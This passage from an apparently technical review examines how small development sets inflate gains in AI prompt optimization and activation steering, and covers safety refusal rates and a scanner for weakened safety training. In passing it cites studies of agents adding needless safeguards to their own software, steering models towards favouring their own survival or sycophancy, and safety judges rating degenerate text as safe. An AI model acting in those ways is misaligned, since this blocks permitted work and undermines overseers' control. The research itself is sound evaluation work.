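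Keep-if-better also becomes stricter when the loop reuses the same items, because each new rewrite has to beat an earlier winner's inflated score. Hu and Tang call this "lock-in". Consistent with this, rewrites accepted against an earlier winner with 16 items overstated their gains by 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 that the formula gives for fresh items. In an exploratory comparison on TREC with only three runs per condition, the loop accepted twice as many rewrites when it drew 64 new items every generation as when it reused the same items, but its final gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. Hu and Tang do not claim to have isolated the cause.

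*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) reports a more favourable result for a strict test. The experiments gave small models a harmful instruction that one of the proposed edits could remove, so each run contained one very large real improvement among many useless changes. The keep-if-better rule accepted about three changes per run, and 30–42% of them brought no improvement on 120 fresh problems. The strict test accepted only the real improvement. Final accuracy was the same under both rules for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. For a 3-billion-parameter model, it was 20 points higher with the strict test, but that difference was within the variation between the five runs.

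The two studies are compatible because an improvement of more than 50 points passes almost any test, while the TREC loops improved in smaller steps that a strict test tends to block. ZayxShawn also found that keep-if-better gradually damaged the weakest model when no real improvement was available. Hu and Tang saw similar losses in their exploratory runs but not in the pre-registered ones.

Acceptance rules can sometimes be made stricter without a drawback. *Phantom Guardrails* (2026) followed agents that add safeguards to their own software, sometimes against failures that never happened. After four rounds, 11 of 60 systems had such a needless safeguard when the rule accepted any change that did not lower the score, compared with only 2 when it required an improvement. Ties are common on small development sets, so how the rule treats them can matter as much as a significance threshold.

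*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) proposes a check on items that the agent never sees and that are kept separate from the final test. This avoids halving an already small development set, but someone has to supply the extra items.

### Scoring the start and finish on 64 unused items

A simpler remedy is to leave the loop unchanged and score its result on items not used for selection. Hu and Tang did this for the starting instruction and the instruction each run had reached after 19 generations. With 64 such items, this takes 128 extra answers, a tenth of the 1,280 that a loop with 16 development items uses to score its candidates.

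The table compares estimates of the gain across 151 runs with 16 development items. The true gain averaged 6.2 points. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, which includes both bias and random noise.

| Estimate of the gain | Extra answers | Average bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development set | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Development set, corrected by the shrinkage factor | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
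| 16 unused items | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| 64 unused items | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 unused items | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

The shrinkage correction looks good on average because its errors cancel across tasks. It removed too much on TREC, where the first gains were large and real, and too little on Banking77 and GSM8K. For keep-if-better loops, the remaining bias within a single setting ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points.

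Scoring on the 64 unused items removed the average bias, but a typical estimate was still off by about 6 points, nearly as much as the average true gain. The noise formula gives a similar error, 5.6 points, for 64 items if a fifth of the verdicts differ. A frozen safety test with 50 prompts could therefore easily miss a true gain of 5 points. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

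### Do other audits agree?

Several other audits from 2026 also found that reported gains shrank or disappeared under closer examination, though not always because of selection.

The closest match is a separate test of GEPA. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) compares GEPA with SkillOpt, which edits a document of written advice for the model. The paper also simulates how large a gain the best candidate would typically show if no candidate had a real effect. These are the results for DeepSeek V4 Flash, in points on a 100-point scale (the exact measure varies by row).

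| Optimizer and task | Development items | Development gain | Typical gain from luck alone | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA (questions about several documents) | 100 | 1.3 | 2.6 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 100 | 0.8 | 5.9 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 (mathematics) | 50 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 100 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 4.4 |

Only the last development gain was clearly larger than luck would produce, and it was the only one that largely held up. Luck could explain more of one 6.0-point gain than the other, because one came from 20 candidates on 50 items and the other from three candidates on 100. However, a development gain larger than luck would produce does not guarantee a held-out gain. With a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, SkillOpt gained 15.6 points on the HotpotQA development set and lost 3.2 on held-out questions.

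Two other GEPA studies also suggest that the result depends heavily on the task. In *MAGE* (2026), prompts that GEPA had optimized on 30 examples scored 34.0% on the test set, compared with 62.4% for the original prompt. *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) compared the development and test scores of ten candidates for each model and task. On HoVer, a fact-checking task, the correlation was 0.63 for a GPT model and −0.06 for a Qwen model. On IFBench, an instruction-following task, it was near zero for both. Correlations from ten candidates are imprecise, especially since all ten had already been selected.

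Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, studied automatic changes to an agent's "harness", meaning the prompts, tools and control code around the model. They divided 89 command-line tasks into 45 for developing the harness, 10 for choosing a version and 34 for the final test. Averaged over three models, the test score was 63.2% both before and after the changes. They attribute this to severe overfitting, but the evidence for that is weak. Even when they developed and tested the harness on the same tasks, the success rate on a single attempt rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%, so there was little improvement that could fail to carry over to new tasks.

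Wang and colleagues found that letting Claude Opus 4.8 revise its harness as it played raised its average score on the long puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 from 43.3 to 77.5. Each harness was specific to one game, so the result shows that the model adapted successfully to each game, but not whether the same changes would help elsewhere.

*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that write down lessons after each task and consult them later. On a set of web-browsing tasks, one such method beat an agent without memory by 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). The tasks normally run roughly from easy to hard, and when the researchers shuffled them, the same method finished 4.5 points below the agent without memory. The loss looks more like distribution shift than the winner's curse, which cannot explain it because these agents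 don't choose among scored candidates.

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, examined noise in the test itself. They trained the model Qwen3-8B on its own answers and evaluated an untrained copy in the same way. When scored on one answer per problem, the untrained copy appeared to lose the ability to solve 9 of 200 mathematics problems and gain the ability to solve 6 others, mostly because of how the server batches requests. Hu and Tang found the same problem on GSM8K, where up to 9.8% of the verdicts for an identical instruction differed between two runs. Xu and colleagues did find a real gain when they trained the model on answers from a stronger one, with accuracy on competition mathematics rising by 13 to 16 points in all three runs.

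They also measured safety before and after self-training. On a ten-prompt test, the refusal rate appeared to fall by 10 points, in line with earlier reports that such training weakens safety. With 50 prompts, the effect disappeared. They then ran the larger test three times on the same saved models, and the refusal rate changed by −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points. The −11.5 result was statistically significant and would have looked like a real loss of safety if it had been the only run. They could conclude only that any change was smaller than about 11 points.

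## Why are top-k, strength and ranking rules easy to overfit?

Steering strength and top-k are numbers, so comparing nearby values can sometimes expose a lucky result. For example, a large gain at strength 2.0 looks suspicious if 1.5 and 2.5 do little. This comparison is only useful if the true gain changes smoothly with the value and the best value is roughly the same for different prompts, and both conditions often fail. Ranking rules, like rewritten prompts, have no natural order, so there are no nearby values to compare.

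### Strength: a rise, a peak and a collapse

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out what should happen as a researcher turns up the strength of a mean-difference vector. They analysed a simplified language model that has learned its training data perfectly. Each possible next token z has a log-odds score M(z), which measures how much more likely the token is after the examples that show the target behaviour than after the contrasting ones. In this model, steering multiplies each token's original probability $p_0(z)$ by an exponential factor and then rescales the results to add up to one:

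$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p_0(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_y p_0(y)\,e^{\alpha M(y)}}$$

The slope of the logarithm of this probability with respect to strength is $M(z) - \bar{M}_\alpha$, where $\bar{M}_\alpha$ is the average score of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. As strength increases, probability moves to high-scoring tokens and the average rises. A token therefore becomes more likely until the average overtakes its score, and less likely after that. Only the tokens with the highest score keep gaining, and at extreme strengths they take almost all the probability. Experiments on eleven language models supported the theory's predictions.

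The peak comes at a different strength for each prompt. In an invented example, the next token can be "Sure" (score 0), "Sorry" (score 1) or a meaningless fragment (score 2). Prompt A starts with probabilities of 90%, 9.9% and 0.1% for the three tokens, and prompt B starts with 99%, 0.999% and 0.001%.

| Strength | Chance of "Sorry" on prompt A | Chance of "Sorry" on prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% |
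| 3.4 | 62% | 23% |
| 4.5 | 50% | 46% |
| 5.75 | 24% | 61% |

The best strength is near 3.4 for a development set made up mostly of prompts like A, and near 5.75 for one made up mostly of prompts like B. In a set of 20 or 50 prompts, the mix varies by chance, so the best strength does too. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest adapting the strength to each prompt, but the rule for adapting it usually has its own settings.

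*Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that the safety gain peaked sharply at one strength in two reasoning models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The method has one direction for each of 20 safety principles, and uses a direction only when the prompt's activation is closer to the average unsafe example than to the average safe one. The paper tested strengths from 0.5 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5, and those below 2.0 did little or nothing. At 2.0, the share of unsafe responses fell from 60% to 15% in the smaller model and from 80% to 40% in the larger one. At 2.5, part of the gain disappeared.

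Each condition had 20 prompts, so the smaller model went from 12 unsafe responses to 3, and the larger one from 16 to 8. Changes that large are unlikely to be luck alone, and both models reassuringly peaked at the same strength. The exact position of the peak is less certain. If two neighbouring strengths give different verdicts on a fifth of the prompts, the standard error of the difference between them is 10 percentage points, or two prompts.

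Li and colleagues also used sets of 20 prompts to choose among 12 steered configurations per model, which varied the layer, the rule for selecting directions and the tokens to steer. The chosen configuration reduced unsafe final answers by 75% in the smaller model and 50% in the larger one on the 20 prompts, but by 17% and 44% on 2,000 held-out prompts. The scoring rule also differed between the two sets, and the unmodified models gave a much smaller share of unsafe answers on the held-out prompts, so the gap is not a clean measure of how much the 20 prompts overstated the effect.

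The larger model scored best when steering was applied to the first eight generated tokens. This cut unsafe responses from 80% to 15%, but the text was repetitive or off-topic. A judge can rate such text as safe because it contains no usable harmful content. Li and colleagues noticed the problem by reading the outputs and rejected the configuration. Automatic checks may not be enough to catch it. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports settings in which standard detectors for loops and abnormal length flagged none of the outputs, even though the variety of words had fallen to a third of its normal level.

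Measured safety can also keep rising while the model becomes less useful. Yeon, Cinus and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering*, tried three strengths of a method that steers with thousands of autoencoder directions. As strength increased, the validation safety score rose from 54% to 83% and then 88%, while accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 71% to 70% and then 61%. They chose the middle strength, whereas choosing on safety alone would have led them to the highest.

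### Top-k: a curve with real bumps and false ones

In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) tested 15 values of k, from 100 to 1,500 features, with four ranking rules on two small models. The three tasks were following a supplied text when it contradicts the model's own knowledge, writing with positive sentiment, and avoiding toxic language. As k increased, success usually rose quickly and then levelled off or fell, and it did not rise steadily under any of the rules.

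Some of the unevenness is probably real. Lower-ranked features may do nothing or steer the model in the wrong direction. Sparse autoencoders also tend to split one concept into several similar features, and some of these rank low even though they would steer the model well. Adding the next hundred features can therefore help or hurt. When Liu and colleagues used ten times as many features for the toxicity task, success fell by 1.4 to 3.3 points.

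If the true curve can have bumps, an isolated peak may be real, but a small development set would produce peaks even if k made no difference. Suppose all 15 values of k work equally well and each score has a separate error of 4.5 points, as in the earlier example with 50 prompts. The gap between the best and worst scores would then average about 16 points, or somewhat less because neighbouring values of k share most of their features. The plot would still seem to show that k matters a great deal. The middle of a broad plateau is a safer choice than a lone peak, because chance would have to raise several neighbouring scores at once to create the plateau.

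Liu and colleagues then tested the ranking itself. They kept the 50 highest-ranked features, replaced the next 50 with 50 chosen at random from ranks 51 to 150, and repeated this 32 times. Some of the partly random sets steered better than the original top 100.

This is good evidence that features in the middle ranks are nearly interchangeable. It is weaker evidence that any particular random set is better, because the best of 32 equally good sets will score about two standard deviations above their average by luck. Before adopting one of the winning sets, a researcher would have to test it again on new prompts.

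For their main comparison, Liu and colleagues chose k for each method from the curves they had already plotted. They made an exception for one rule on the toxicity task with Llama 2 7B. That rule's score looked abnormally high, but the model no longer produced meaningful text, so they used 100 features instead.

### A rank is an estimate

A feature's rank depends on the text used to calculate it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured this effect in Qwen3 1.7B. They gave the model 20 open-ended questions, such as what fascinates it, and 20 practical tasks, such as writing a recipe. They collected 100 responses to each, then ranked autoencoder features by how much more strongly they activated on answers with philosophical vocabulary than on the rest.

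To test the ranking, they resampled the responses with replacement and reranked the features 500 times at the main layer. The 12 leading features stayed in the top 50 every time, and the 95% interval for the first feature's rank was 1 to 2. With about 4,000 responses and the leading features well ahead of most others, the top of the list was very stable.

However, all of those responses came from 40 prompts, and the resampling varied the responses rather than the prompts. A ranking based on 40 other prompts could differ by more than the intervals suggest.

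Changing the ranking rule could also change a feature's rank substantially. The feature with the largest raw difference between philosophical and practical answers ranked only 15th under Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's rule, which averages two standardised comparisons. A high rank didn't guarantee a useful effect either. Steering hard with one of the top 50 features raised the share of answers with philosophical vocabulary from 50% to 92%, while steering equally hard with another of them made 89% of the outputs degenerate.

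Even when the top 12 features are stable, it can be unclear which features belong just inside a cut-off of 100. Liu and colleagues measured how closely each feature aligned with a direction trained to recognise the behaviour, and found that alignment dropped steeply after the first few ranks. Features further down have more similar alignment, so small errors can easily reorder them. This probably explains why replacing half of the top 100 at random sometimes gave a better result.

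Yeon and colleagues compared seven ways of scoring and combining directions. Their measure was the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. On validation prompts, the seven rules scored between 68.5 and 90.1 points. The winning rule combined three scores for each direction:

- how smoothly the direction varies across neurons that tend to activate together
- how well it predicts harmfulness
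- how much it reduces harmful answers when applied, minus any refusals it causes on harmless prompts

The method with this rule then scored 74.1 to 78.9 on three outside benchmarks, 11 to 16 points below its validation score. The benchmarks contain different kinds of prompts, so the drop mixes selection bias with distribution shift. Yeon and colleagues report the other six rules only on validation prompts, so it is unclear whether the winner would also have come first elsewhere. The rule may have had an advantage on the validation prompts because its third score was measured on them. Without that score, the combination reached 78.0 points instead of 90.1.

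### Directions estimated from a few pairs

The steering direction is an estimate as well, and a small sample can make it look better than it is. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, built a scanner that checks whether someone has weakened a model's safety training. For each of three safety concepts, it uses 16 pairs of prompts, such as "How do I build an explosive device at home?" and the same question about a birdhouse. The scanner computes the mean-difference direction and measures how far apart the two groups lie along it:

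$$\text{separation} = \frac{\text{mean position of harmful prompts} - \text{mean position of harmless prompts}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

A model passes if its separation is above 3.5. Messenger scanned 14 models for all three concepts and resampled the pairs to get a 95% interval for each of the 42 scores. The median interval was 3.36 standard deviations wide, and 26 of the 42 intervals included 3.5. For most of the scores, then, 16 pairs were too few to tell whether the model should pass.

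The scores should also tend to be too high, because the scanner uses the same pairs to find the direction and to measure the separation. Some of the difference between the two groups' averages is due to chance, and the direction partly reflects that chance difference. If activations varied equally in m independent ways and the groups did not really differ, n examples per group would still give an apparent separation of about $\sqrt{2m/n}$ standard deviations. With m = 8, that is 1 for 16 examples per group and 0.3 for 160. The scanner also chooses the layer with the greatest separation, which adds a second upward bias.

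Messenger's clearest example is Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which scored 8.37 on harmful content, above its interval of 3.64 to 7.95. Messenger recommends reporting the lower end of the interval instead of the score. But two base models, which have had no safety training, scored slightly below their intervals, so the intervals don't show a uniform bias. Measuring the separation on pairs that weren't used to find the direction would remove the bias from reusing pairs.

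### Searching fewer settings

Hundia and colleagues used the same measure of separation to decide which layers to try. They ranked the 22 layers by how well the construction examples separated, then tried five strengths at each of the top three. This takes 15 steered runs, compared with 110 for all 22 layers. Inflated separation matters less here because a similar inflation at every layer leaves the ranking unchanged.

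The table shows the median share of the full search's gain that the shorter searches recovered on test examples.

| Where the activations were recorded | Top layer only, 5 runs | Top three layers, 15 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Open-ended: average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Open-ended: just before the response | 80% | 99% |
| Open-ended: last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

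These medians leave out some poor results. For hallucination in Gemma 2 9B, the top three layers reached 76% accuracy on multiple-choice questions, compared with 96% for the full search. For sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B, the shorter search chose a setting that lowered test accuracy from 86% to 82%, a difference of only two answers on 50 test questions.

A shorter search reduces computation more than it reduces bias. If errors are independent, trying 15 configurations instead of 110 reduces the expected inflation of the best score by only about a third, and trying five reduces it by a little more than half. Using the construction examples to choose the layers helps more, because fewer choices then depend on the development prompts.

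Good separation does not guarantee that a model will behave safely. One model in Messenger's study had a separation of 5.45, well above the pass mark, but complied with 97% of harmful requests because someone had fine-tuned it to be "uncensored". Separation can help researchers choose where to steer, but they still have to test the effect on the model's answers.

They can also use activation sizes to limit the range of strengths before looking at any safety scores. At the layers that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered, the average activation had a length of 1,577 in Qwen, 772 in Gemma and 35 in Llama, so they tested strengths up to 1,000, 400 and 10 respectively. Researchers can then use a fluency or capability limit, fixed in advance, to remove settings that break the model. They can choose the lowest strength that works from the remaining settings, instead of the one with the highest score.

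### A search on ten examples that transferred

In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) chose their settings in much this way, using only ten examples. They studied retraction, in which a model takes back a wrong answer without being asked. For example, a model might name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, then correct itself. Without steering, three models retracted between 1.5% and 26% of their wrong answers, even though they gave the right facts when asked separately.

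Yang and Jia used 2,400 questions unrelated to retraction to compute a direction for whether the model treats an answer as true. They then searched by hand for the fewest layers and the lowest strength that caused retractions and still produced natural text. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B at layers 0 to 30 instead of 6 to 14, it always wrote "nor" right after its answer. They rejected such settings even though the result technically counted as a retraction.

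The chosen settings raised retraction to more than 70% on test sets of roughly 800 to 1,300 examples. They also worked on a second dataset, about celebrities and their parents, although all ten tuning examples came from the first. Steering in the opposite direction with the same settings reduced retraction to nearly zero.

Ten examples were enough partly because the effect was so large. A setting that causes seven retractions in ten is easy to tell apart from an unmodified model that makes one or two. Ten examples could not have distinguished a 70% setting from an 80% one, but Yang and Jia only needed a setting that worked with little disruption, so their rule gave much less weight to lucky high scores than a search for the maximum would have. They also used far more data to find the direction than to choose the settings.

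Yang and Jia wanted to show that the direction controls retraction, and their figure of more than 70% includes retractions of correct answers. Most safety interventions have a harder target because they must change the answers to harmful prompts without changing the others, and ten examples are rarely enough to measure both effects.

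## Do steering settings hold up when they are frozen and retested?

Steering settings can keep their effect when they are frozen and retested. In Raj's study, the average behavioural gain was 12.5 percentage points on the development set and 12.4 on the test set. But many of the same settings failed a second check, which tested whether the model kept its general capabilities.

### How Raj chose the settings

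Raj used mean-difference vectors to steer four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5). The seven behaviours were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, accepting correction or shutdown, favouring the model's own survival, preferring immediate rewards, and cooperating with other AI systems. Each question has two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour. The score is the probability the model gives that answer when only those two are considered, averaged over all the questions.

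For each model and behaviour, the procedure had four steps:

1. Steer at every layer with strengths of −1 and +1, and find the layer where the two scores differ most.
2. Try eight strengths between −2 and 2 at the nine layers around it. Keep the layer with the largest combined gain, adding the best result in each direction.
3. At that layer, measure how each strength changes accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a passage). A strength passes if the lower end of the 95% interval for every benchmark stays within the limit, which is a loss of 1, 3 or 5 points.
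4. Choose the passing strength with the largest behavioural gain, or leave the model unsteered if none qualifies.

Raj then froze the setting and tested it on new examples. The setting survived if the interval for its behavioural gain was above zero and it met the same capability rule on new benchmark questions. The test sets had 68 to 300 examples for behaviour and 1,172 to 1,500 for capability.

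The study ran the procedure in both directions, so some settings made the model more sycophantic or less likely to refuse. It therefore tests whether steering effects carry over to new examples, and only some of those effects would make a model safer.

### Behavioural gains survived more often than capability

Across the three limits, Raj's procedure chose 109 different steered settings. A setting's development and test gains differed by 1.9 points on average, and the rank correlation between them was 0.945. Because this correlation was calculated across settings chosen for different models and behaviours, it doesn't show that development gains correctly ranked the candidate steering strengths for any one behaviour.

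Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, and the same was true of vectors built after randomly swapping the labels within the example pairs. The gains therefore came from the learned direction, not just from disturbing the activations.

Capability was less reliable, especially under the strictest limit.

| Limit on capability loss | Left unsteered | Steered settings | Survived both checks |
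|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 32 | 24 | 9 (38%) |
| 3 points | 1 | 55 | 40 (73%) |
| 5 points | 0 | 56 | 43 (77%) |

At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 settings kept their behavioural gain, but only 9 passed the capability check again. At the 3-point limit, 48 of 55 kept the gain and 44 passed the capability check. The counts for individual models are too small to rank the models. For example, four of Mistral's five settings held up at the 1-point limit, but at 3 points Mistral had the lowest share of settings that held up among the four models.

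### Why a setting chosen at the limit is fragile

The choice of strength can explain much of this pattern. What follows is reasoning, and Raj did not test it directly.

Stronger steering usually changes the behaviour more and damages capability more. A rule that picks the largest behaviour change within a limit on capability loss therefore tends to pick a setting that only just passes. If the lower end of the interval for that setting's capability change lies exactly on the limit, it is about equally likely to move up or down on a new sample of the same size, so the setting fails about half the time. Selection raises the failure rate slightly, because some settings that narrowly passed did so by luck. Failure is also more likely when several benchmarks are close to the limit; with two exactly on it and independent errors, the setting passes both about a quarter of the time.

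At the 1-point limit, 9 of 24 settings passed, which is compatible with each setting having a 50% chance of passing. With that chance, nine or fewer would pass 15% of the time if the settings were independent, but they are not really independent because they share models and benchmark questions. At looser limits, more settings were probably well within the limit, either because the next strength on the grid would have gone far past it or because they were already at the maximum strength of 2.

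Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, showed a similar problem with classifiers. They wanted a classifier that wrongly flags at most 5% of ordinary cases, so in each of 1,000 simulated datasets they chose the lowest threshold that kept the measured rate within 5%. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true rate within the limit. Choosing the threshold by cross-validation, which averages the error over several parts of the data, did no better.

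Their remedy is to choose a stricter threshold, so that the chance of breaking the limit is small. For over-refusal, with a limit of 5% and a development set of 100 harmless prompts, a setting should refuse at most one prompt rather than five. A setting with a true refusal rate of 5% would refuse one or none only 3.7% of the time. With 500 prompts, a setting could refuse up to 16, or 3.2%. These figures apply to a single setting, and a search over many settings would need a wider margin.

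Raj's rule already includes a margin, because the lower end of the interval has to stay within the limit. A setting that passes therefore probably has a true loss smaller than the limit. But the setting has to meet the same margin again on the test's new questions, so it can fail even if its true loss is acceptable.

With a 1-point limit, even a setting that does no harm can fail. Suppose steering changes whether the model is right on 5% of 1,500 benchmark questions, and those answers are equally likely to improve or get worse. The standard error is about 0.58 points, so the interval extends 1.1 points below the measured change. The setting would pass on a single benchmark only 41% of the time. With a 3-point limit, it would almost always pass.

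Raj gives the same caveat that wide intervals, rather than real damage to capability, may explain part of the low survival rate at 1 point. The 15 failures therefore can't all be counted as losses greater than one point.

A researcher can make a second pass more likely by leaving extra room when choosing the strength. With the same standard error of 0.58 points, about one more point of room raises the chance of passing again on one benchmark from 50% to 90%. Under a 3-point limit, the researcher would then accept only strengths with a measured loss of 0.8 points or less. Under a 1-point limit, the measured accuracy would have to rise by more than a point, so 1,500 questions are too few to make that limit practical.

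### Capabilities and domains outside the original test

Raj then tested the settings chosen under the 3-point limit on tasks not used to select them. On 64 GSM8K arithmetic problems, accuracy fell by an average of 10.2 points. The drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 conditions, as expected with so few problems. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, perplexity rose by an average of 6.6%, meaning the models got worse at predicting the next token. Stronger steering was closely associated with worse prediction.

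So limiting the loss on three benchmarks didn't prevent a larger average loss on a fourth, GSM8K. One likely reason is that the first three involve choosing among given answers, whereas GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution. A small error early in that solution can make the final answer wrong.

To test whether sycophancy steering carries over to a new domain, Raj built vectors from questions about language-processing research and tested them on political questions, then did the reverse, keeping the layers and strengths the same. The effect went in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases and was statistically clear in nine. In the nine cases with a clear gain in the original domain, the vectors kept a median of 46.5% of that gain in the new one.

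The results behind that median vary widely. The table shows, in percentage points, the results of steering away from sycophancy with vectors built from the research questions.

| Model | Gain on research questions | Gain on political questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 13.2 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 26.4 | 7.0 |
| Mistral | 3.7 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3.6 | 8.5 |

The two largest gains shrank the most in absolute terms. Mistral became slightly more sycophantic, and Qwen's gain more than doubled. Hallucination steering transferred more consistently. On 150 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, seven of eight settings moved the score in the intended direction, by 3.5 to 9.2 points.

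The side effects of steering can also change while its main effect stays the same. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, chose a strength for each steering method on English prompts and then used it unchanged on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts. They scored each answer from 0 to 2 on expression of the target concept, relevance to the question, and fluency. With a mean-difference vector, the concept score rose by 0.31 in both English and the other languages. But relevance fell by 0.27 in English and 0.61 in the other languages, and fluency fell by 0.26 in English and 0.58 in the others.

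Yang and colleagues compared 13 methods. Relevance fell more in the new languages than in English for 11 of them, and fluency fell more for 9. They chose the steering strengths on the same English prompts that they used for scoring. They acknowledge that this may make the English results look better than they should, but it is unlikely to explain a loss that more than doubles.

### Free-form answers

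Raj's main test used questions with two fixed answers, but most users ask a model to write its own answer. Raj therefore gave the steered models 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours. A judge model rated how strongly each response showed the behaviour, from 0 to 4, without being told how the response had been steered.

| Behaviour | Steered away from it | Unsteered | Steered towards it |
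|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only the sycophancy scores followed the intended order. Steering towards refusal did not increase refusals, and steering away from hallucination gave a higher hallucination score than no steering. The differences for these two behaviours are small, and Raj did not check the judge's ratings against human ones. Still, a developer who relied on the two-answer results would have expected the hallucination setting to reduce hallucination.

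Some responses were also still running after 4,096 tokens, so Raj removed the 12 of 288 groups of three responses that contained at least one of them. All 12 groups came from Llama 3.1, seven when it was steered away from refusal and five when it was steered towards hallucination. Removing whole groups keeps the comparison fair, but it also leaves some of the worst failures out of the averages.

### Choosing the settings again on five random splits

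Another way to check a tuned result is to repeat the tuning on different splits of the same questions. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where Steering Signals Come From* when studying which activations make the best steering vectors. Their 20 target behaviors included mentioning coffee, sounding angry, giving nonsensical answers and refusing to answer. A response counted as a success if it showed the target behavior and was still readable.

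They compared three sources for the vectors:

- The answer source averages activations over text that already shows the behaviour.
- The instruction source gives the model an instruction and a question, and uses the activation just before it would start to answer.
- The combined source adds three worked examples and usually the opening of an answer, and stops just before the behaviour would appear.

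In their main experiments, Ye and colleagues used the same questions for tuning and scoring, and reported the best score from a grid of layers and strengths. As a check, they split the questions at random five times. Each time, they chose the strength and both layers (the one that supplies the vector and the one they steer) on one part, then scored the result on the other. The table shows the advantage over the answer source, in percentage points.

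| Model and source | Tuned and scored on the same questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction | 21.7 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, combined | 27.0 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, combined | 44.7 | 41.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction | 30.5 | 28.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, combined | 34.4 | 32.0 |

All six advantages shrank, but only by 2 to 3 points, and all the held-out intervals excluded zero. This is good evidence that the choice of source matters, but weaker evidence of any one source's success rate. Ye and colleagues tuned both sides of each comparison, so subtracting one score from the other cancels any inflation they share. They warn that the best scores from the grid may overstate what a single setting fixed in advance would achieve.

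The refusal target also differs from a safety goal. Steering counted as successful when the model refused ordinary questions, such as how to begin the day well, but a safety test would count those refusals as over-refusal.

### What the successful tests have in common

The clearest shared feature is an effect that is large compared with the noise. Hundia and colleagues chose among 110 settings using only 50 questions. By the earlier calculation, this could produce a false gain of 11 to 16 points even if every setting were useless. But on 50 separate test questions, the settings from their full search improved accuracy by a median of 32 points across the 15 combinations of model and behaviour. In the best case, accuracy rose from 24% to 98%. In the weakest, sycophancy in Llama 3.1, it rose from 86% to 88%, a difference of one question.

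A short list of candidates is a less convincing explanation, because Raj's layer search covered more than 100 settings for each model and behaviour, about as many as Hundia and colleagues tried. But Raj's procedure did limit the role of luck. Raj chose the layer by its combined effect in both directions, then chose from at most four strengths in each direction. The capability limit sometimes ruled out the strength with the highest behavioural score, so the final choice depended less on which score happened to be highest.

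Adequate test sets also helped, and whether a test set is adequate depends on the measure as well as the number of examples. Raj's score uses the probability of an answer, so it can reflect a small change on every question, while a right-or-wrong verdict changes only when the answer flips, and then completely. If a fifth of the verdicts changed, two measurements of the same gain on separate sets of 200 questions would typically differ by 3.6 points, about twice the difference Raj found. A harmful-response rate is based on verdicts, so a safety test of the same size will usually be noisier than Raj's.

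Steering that works on held-out examples for one model may also fail for another. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) reports steering five models to correct plus and minus signs in mathematics. The researchers fixed their predictions and pass marks before seeing the held-out cases, and 23 of 29 checks passed. Steering corrected between 4% and 93% of the held-out errors, depending on the model and task.

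Whether a frozen setting passes also depends on how large a gain the test requires. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose one strength for each method on separate calibration data and froze it. On two-answer refusal questions, mean-difference steering raised test accuracy in all four models, by 8 to 22 points, and inference-time intervention raised it by 2 to 42. All eight combinations of method and model still failed the benchmark's control test, which requires a high enough final score, a large enough improvement and a stable effect across questions. Mean-difference steering passed the capability test in all four models, while inference-time intervention failed it in all four. Raj required only that the behavioural gain be clearly above zero, so a setting could pass Raj's check and still fail the control test.

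## Is the failure overfitting, or a change in the prompts or the model?

A frozen configuration can lose its gain because its development score was lucky, because the test prompts differ in kind from the development prompts, or because the model has changed. Each cause needs a different remedy. A larger development set makes it less likely that a configuration is selected by luck, but it won't help with unfamiliar prompts if the extra examples all come from the same source as the original ones.

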